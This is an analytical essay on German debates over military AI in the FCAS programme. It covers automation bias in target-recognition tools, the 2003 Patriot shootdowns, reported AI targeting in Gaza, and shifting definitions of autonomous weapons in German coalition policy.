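In 2024, Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber, who study technology and society, published the most thorough public criticism of the demonstrator. They argued that an operator who uses the background checks on all or most of the objects loses the speed that justified the automation, while one who skips them has to trust the system. They also doubted that the checks explain very much. Highlighting a radar and a cannon does not show how the software identified them, or how it classified the vehicle as an SA-22 and not something else. The scene they examined was also easy, with two visible vehicles, both probably targets. In a busy street the software would have to preselect objects, and somebody would have to choose a cut-off, knowing that a low one produces false alarms and a high one hides real targets.

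Hälterlein and Weber's other main point was about automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system recommends. It can lead an operator to confirm a false target, or to overlook a real one because the software did not mark it. They suspected that precise percentages make this worse by looking objective. They concluded that holding operators fully responsible for the resulting errors would be inappropriate, which directly challenges Koch and Keisinger's principle of accountable responsibility.

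The dilemma is real but overstated, because software that searches a district in seconds saves minutes, and the operator can use some of them for checking. With a minute's warning, she is still much better off if she has four candidates to check, but not if she has 118. The demand for explanations is also excessive, since a person can recognise a cannon in an enlarged photograph without knowing how a neural network works. However, the photograph has to be clear, and the enemy can cover a cannon with a tarpaulin.

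An interview with Koch and Rieks, the former deputy chief of the air force, in the same issue of Ethik und Militär contains a reply to Hälterlein and Weber, though it does not name them. Rieks rejected the argument that armed forces should do without AI because people are too slow for it. In his view, people can stay in the loop only with AI, because nobody could handle the data and the speed without it. The software should indicate how certain it is, and a human must always be able to override it. Koch compared the operator to a hunter who does not know what goes on inside his dog but has learned from training and experience what it can do. The demonstrator is meant to give operators this kind of familiarity with the AI, including the ways an enemy can disrupt it.

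This is a strong argument against removing the software and leaving the operator alone with forty screens, but it is weaker on automation bias. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that neither training nor explicit instructions to check the recommendations reliably prevents the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Rieks mentioned an air force test of planning software after which the operators said they would always have made the same choice as the AI. He wondered whether an adviser that only confirms what people think is any use. One might also wonder whether the operators would have noticed a bad suggestion. Rieks also saw reason to put people second in cases of doubt, which is hard to reconcile with a general right to override. His example was the 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen, which the aircraft's warning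 systems would have prevented if a controller had not intervened.

The demonstrator could be used to settle part of the disagreement. Its developers could deliberately mark a few ordinary lorries as SA-22s, leave a few real SA-22s unmarked, and count how often users accept these errors at five, 30 and 60 seconds. The same users could then do the task without AI.

### Patriot

Air defence crews have already provided some evidence about over-trust. The minutes of the FCAS Forum's meeting on 31 March 2023 include an unattributed remark that the American Patriot system had worked with highly automated functions for 30 years "without raising any significant questions", and that people performed the ethically and legally critical functions in that system too. The minutes from five months earlier contain much the same remark.

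The remark is wrong about the questions. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Tornado's identification signal did not reach the first battery, and the software classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, far longer than the three to five seconds the panel discussed. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms.

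The two Patriot shootdowns show that having a person perform the critical function is a poor safeguard if the software has already classified the target for that person. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, counted them among the fatal decisions that automation bias contributed to. Patriot has also destroyed many real missiles, and two shootdowns do not show that its crews would do better without automation.

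Later research has produced similar findings. In *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, Nadibaidze (2025) cites research, including a 2021 study of air defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, which found that current ways of designing and using such systems can reduce people's role in decisions on the use of force. The 47 specialists in her project included soldiers, lawyers and engineers. Their recommendations include "trust but verify" and interfaces that let users notice when a system is not working as planned, and they warn against reducing human decisions to a veto or nominal approval.

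The demonstrator's "investigate" button is a sensible attempt to avoid this, provided operators have the time and permission to use it. The British inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

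## Support tools, autonomous weapons and German policy, 2018 to 2026

The demonstrator is a support tool whose software proposes targets for a person to confirm or reject. Koch and Keisinger's political case depends on distinguishing such tools from autonomous weapons. In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, they wrote that people must not equate the two, and that AI in defence helps soldiers evaluate more data than they could read, after which the armed forces decide what to do with the results. They called autonomous weapons "a military horror scenario" and thought Germany was right to oppose them at the UN.

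Koch and Keisinger also argued against renouncing military AI. If only Western countries gave it up, the gesture would be largely symbolic, and those countries would have more say over the rules if they helped develop the technology. A ban on AI in offensive weapons would also have to cover AI in defences against AI weapons. Forces without AI would be structurally inferior and would aim less precisely, putting more civilians at risk. They concluded that the military use of AI is ethically required as well as justified.

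The point about influence is reasonable, because a government that has never tested target recognition will struggle to judge another government's claims about it. But the point about defences doesn't follow, because states could ban weapons that seek out people and still allow a frigate to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

The claim about civilians matters most, but Koch and Keisinger gave no figures for it. Better sensors can help a pilot spare a bus next to a missile launcher, but if the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, an accurately aimed missile will still kill the lorry's driver.

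### What Koch and Keisinger meant by autonomy

Koch and Keisinger argued for taking part in the technology, except for autonomy, which "must be categorically denied". Other passages in the same chapter are hard to reconcile with this. Koch and Keisinger accepted fully automated effectors in some situations, and their probability threshold for attacks would be pointless unless the system could attack automatically above it. They also wanted a safeguard that blocks all automated engagement if somebody tampers with the controls, and that only special keys can release.

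They wrote that if engineers could translate legal principles into adjustable parameters, "a legally compliant autonomous system" could be possible, subject to simulations, real-life tests and outside audits. They also thought software might increasingly take over checking rules of engagement.

Their definition of autonomy could resolve this. They understood it as a moral right and as the capacity to think for oneself and decide freely, so only people can be autonomous in the proper sense. Azzano, Keisinger and colleagues had similarly distinguished the self-government of individuals from "technical autonomy", meaning a high degree of automation. The Red Cross and the US defence department define an autonomous weapon differently, as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Germany and France proposed another wording in 2021, which referred to weapons completely outside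 a human chain of command.

The definitions give different answers for the same weapon:

| Case | Has a will of its own | Selects and attacks without further human action | Completely outside a human chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks a lorry, and an officer confirms it | No | No | No |
| A ship's crew switches on an automatic defence against missiles | No | Yes | No |
| An officer sends a drone to search a district for six hours without a radio link | No | Yes | Arguably not |
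| A machine starts attacking with no order from anyone | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

If a weapon needs a will of its own to be autonomous, there is no contradiction, because nothing in FCAS would qualify. But a manufacturer could then reject autonomy without giving anything up. If autonomy means a high degree of automation, FCAS would have a great deal of it. The contradiction is real under the Red Cross's definition, because a drone that fires once a score passes a threshold has selected and attacked a target by itself.

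Koch and Keisinger probably meant that no weapon may operate outside human control, and that a highly automated one is acceptable within limits people set. This position is coherent and fits what they had written since 2020, but it turns a categorical rule into a question of degree: how long, how far and against what a weapon may operate before its limits are too loose. They can't settle that question with the word "autonomy", and they would have been clearer without it.

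### How "completely" entered German policy

German politicians' wording on human control of weapons has loosened over time. The Military Aviation Strategy of 2016, in Keisinger and Koch's summary, required a human operator to control every use of a weapon. In the 2018 coalition agreement, the governing parties instead rejected a type of weapon, autonomous weapons "that defy human control" (translation by Azzano and colleagues), and wanted to ban them worldwide. Azzano and colleagues found this position fairly unambiguous, but noted that the government had not officially told the UN it would support a ban.

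In June 2021 Germany and France submitted a joint proposal to the Geneva talks. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2021, states would give up lethal weapons that operate "completely outside a human chain of command and control" and regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous features. The regulated weapons would have to comply with international law, preserve human responsibility at all times and remain under "appropriate/sufficient human control". Later that year, the parties of a new German coalition similarly rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely removed from human control", in the translation Koch and Keisinger used.

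The word *completely* makes a large difference. Suppose the enemy jams the radio link of the drone that is searching a district for six hours. Nobody can call it back, so it fairly plainly defies human control, and the parties of 2018 would have had trouble accepting it. But an officer chose the district, loaded the target profile and ordered the launch, so the drone is not completely removed from human control, and the parties of 2021 could accept it. An air force could meet the later wording with a single order at the start of the mission.

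There are reasonable arguments for keeping the adverb. Without it, a ban might cover ship defences that navies have used for decades, and a narrow ban has a better chance of being adopted because the Geneva talks work by consensus. But hardly any commander would want a weapon outside the chain of command, since nobody could rely on it to attack the right side. The ban would therefore cover weapons that few armed forces want, and the rules for all other weapons would depend on the meaning of "appropriate" or "sufficient". The minutes recorded a lot of convergence on this two-part approach, but the remaining differences were over the details, which contain most of its substance.

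Koch and Keisinger cited the 2021 agreement to show that Germany's position was "clear". Frank Sauer, who sat on the panel with them, disagreed. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, a chapter written around 2022 for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, he pointed out that three successive coalition agreements contained only brief passages on the matter and that Germany still had no up-to-date, binding and official strategy. The Pentagon had had a directive since 2012, and France had adopted the report of an ethics committee. Sauer thought that the lack of a German equivalent made it harder to develop, test and certify systems such as FCAS with allies.

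Sauer also thought autonomous weapons couldn't be sharply separated from others, because almost any weapon would soon be able to select and attack targets at the push of a button. The German armed forces already own some that can, including Patriot and the weapon control systems of frigates. He therefore wanted to regulate what people do, with Germany requiring effective human control over all its weapons. He wanted it to give up any weapons over which it can't ensure such control, and any built to target people by features such as face or gait.

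Under such a rule, a frigate could defend itself automatically against missiles. But infantry in a town who launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, would have to choose the target themselves. This would restrict the armed forces much more than the 2021 wording, because a single order at take-off would not be enough in a town.

The next coalition did not take up the idea in its defence plans. In their coalition agreement (SPD, *Koalitionsvertrag*, 2025), the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to promote AI and uncrewed systems, including combat-capable ones, and to introduce them into the armed forces. They also wanted to continue the groundwork for FCAS and remove obstacles to joint civilian and military research. The defence section has no sentence on autonomous weapons. This omission does not repeal the earlier position, though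 the section was an obvious place to renew it.

The government has meanwhile moved towards Sauer's difficult case. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, a study for the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies in Hamburg, Werner (2026) reported that Germany had decided to equip military units with loitering munitions. He connected this with defence minister Boris Pistorius's aim of making the country fit for war by 2029.

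International rules have come more slowly. In 2021 some delegations in Geneva wanted no further regulation while others wanted a legally binding ban, according to the FCAS Forum's minutes. Sauer thought consensus had been out of reach even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2026 Werner still found no codified international rules on military AI, which left the general law of war as the only binding framework. Even a binding treaty could still allow most of the disputed weapons if it prohibited only those "completely" outside human control.

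### When the person only signs

Christoph Marischka belongs to the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a Tübingen group critical of the military. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS* (2023), he argued that the panel was working towards a very wide definition of human control and a narrow one of autonomous weapons. Such definitions make it easy to call a weapon controlled and hard to call it autonomous, and he thought the panel was probably doing international regulation a disservice.

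As evidence he cited an essay in which Bossong, Rieks and Koch dismissed the term "autonomous weapon systems" as deliberately misleading. Keisinger did not co-write that essay, but in the 2024 chapter he and Koch called the term "misleading" and a "politically charged buzzword", so the criticism applies to him too.

Marischka accepted that the panel seriously wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill. He doubted that the panel would succeed, because a design that waits for a human would be at a disadvantage in combat and sell badly, and France and Spain had little reason to accept those drawbacks. He also thought that FCAS would draw researchers and start-ups into military AI whether or not it was finished. Helsing, a German firm founded in 2021, had already joined IBM and a subsidiary of Rohde & Schwarz to supply the programme's "AI backbone".

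Marischka thought FCAS was unlikely to be completed as planned, and he was right about the fighter. The coalition's 2025 plans suggest he was also right about the momentum. Whether that momentum is bad depends on how exposed Europe would be without the technology, but he said little about this beyond calling for disarmament and regulation.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, questioned how reassuring the distinction between support tools and autonomous weapons is. They accepted that the two differ, since a person can reject a support tool's advice, but argued that time pressure, opaque software and too much trust in the software can leave only a "procedural façade of control".

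Their main example is Israel's alleged use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to press reports based on anonymous sources, automation raised a targeting unit's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and the staff felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. One source said he and others spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, only to check that the target was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases.

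Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time, because the pressure came from superiors rather than the speed of the enemy. The press gave the two figures for different programs, but together they show how much of the haste was a choice. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could check 100 targets in 33 minutes. At ten minutes per target, the checks would take almost 17 hours, which three officers could split within a normal working day.

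Koch and Keisinger were thinking mostly of the pressure that comes from a fast enemy and too much data. A tool built to relieve that pressure can also tempt commanders to order more attacks, and a better screen does not stop them.

Even when the enemy sets the pace, faster software may not give people much more time. Amoroso and colleagues discussed nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but people would have to check the result because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and the check could use up the time gained. The panel's plan to give pilots more time through earlier information has the same weakness, though far less is at stake.

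Operators also have a selfish reason to agree with the software. If an operator overrides it and is wrong, people will blame her personally, but if she follows it, she can blame the AI. Koch and Keisinger's principle that somebody must always answer for an attack does not remove this incentive, and could strengthen it if investigators ask for an explanation only when an operator rejects the recommendation.

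The critics' case is less convincing if one asks how people perform without the software. Werner objected that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives a situation correctly, controls his emotions and thinks before he acts. Real soldiers misidentify people and act out of fear or anger. In modern wars most of them kill from a distance, where compassion is unlikely to restrain them. If human judgement is this unreliable, insisting on it everywhere could lead to more deaths.

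Werner, giving his own view rather than official policy, went much further than Koch and Keisinger. He proposed "adaptive human control", under which people would supervise weapons only where this brings a significant advantage. He would allow weapons with no human in the loop in closed areas at sea, in the air and in space, where he expected only combatants in wartime. He would also allow them in cities if they became better than people at obeying the law of war. Restricting these weapons to closed areas protects civilians but not a country's own pilots. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircrews.

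His figures do not support the comparison with humans, either, because they measure different things. He cited an estimate that misidentification caused 50% to 70% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, alongside the report that Lavender was right 90% of the time. He thought that if these figures held and the trend continued, the consequences would clearly favour the machine. However, if soldiers misidentified the target in one attack out of 100, and these mistakes accounted for 60% of the civilians killed, the soldiers' error rate would still be 1%, a tenth of Lavender's.

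The stronger point in the reply is that removing the software would not give anybody more time or better eyesight. Amoroso and colleagues asked for systems that slow people down before grave decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that teaches "reflective skepticism", not for the software's removal. Koch and Keisinger similarly wrote that soldiers should not confirm a recommendation merely because they trust it.

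The two sides therefore agree more on engineering than on politics. Koch and Keisinger treated it as reassuring that a tool only supports decisions, but the reports from Gaza, if accurate, show that it is not. A government could respond by judging both support tools and autonomous weapons by what the responsible person was able to know and do.

### Precise weapons and deadlier wars

On 8 December 2025, about two years after he gave up the FCAS campaign, Keisinger published his opinion piece against the "illusion" of clean high-tech warfare in Security.Table, a German security briefing. He argued that new technologies make war more lethal and increase the number of casualties. In 2024 he and Koch had written that doing without AI would put more civilians at risk. Both claims can be true, although they seem to conflict.

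Suppose that an air force without AI carries out 100 attacks and kills an average of two civilians in each, 200 in all. With AI, it kills half as many civilians per attack but finds targets so quickly that it carries out 400 attacks, and the total rises to 400 deaths. Koch and Keisinger's claim was about how precisely a force can find its targets, while Keisinger's later thesis was about the toll of whole wars. Someone can believe both and still think that Europe needs military AI, so the later thesis alone does not show that Keisinger changed his mind.

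The history is more mixed than Keisinger's thesis suggests. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy found that armies had responded to deadlier weapons over the centuries by spreading out, so the share of soldiers killed or wounded per day of battle tended to fall. City residents can't easily spread out, so Keisinger's warning is more plausible for civilians than for soldiers.

If he is right, the 2024 argument is incomplete. Greater precision would make military AI ethically required only if commanders did not use the AI's speed to attack so many more targets that total harm still rose.
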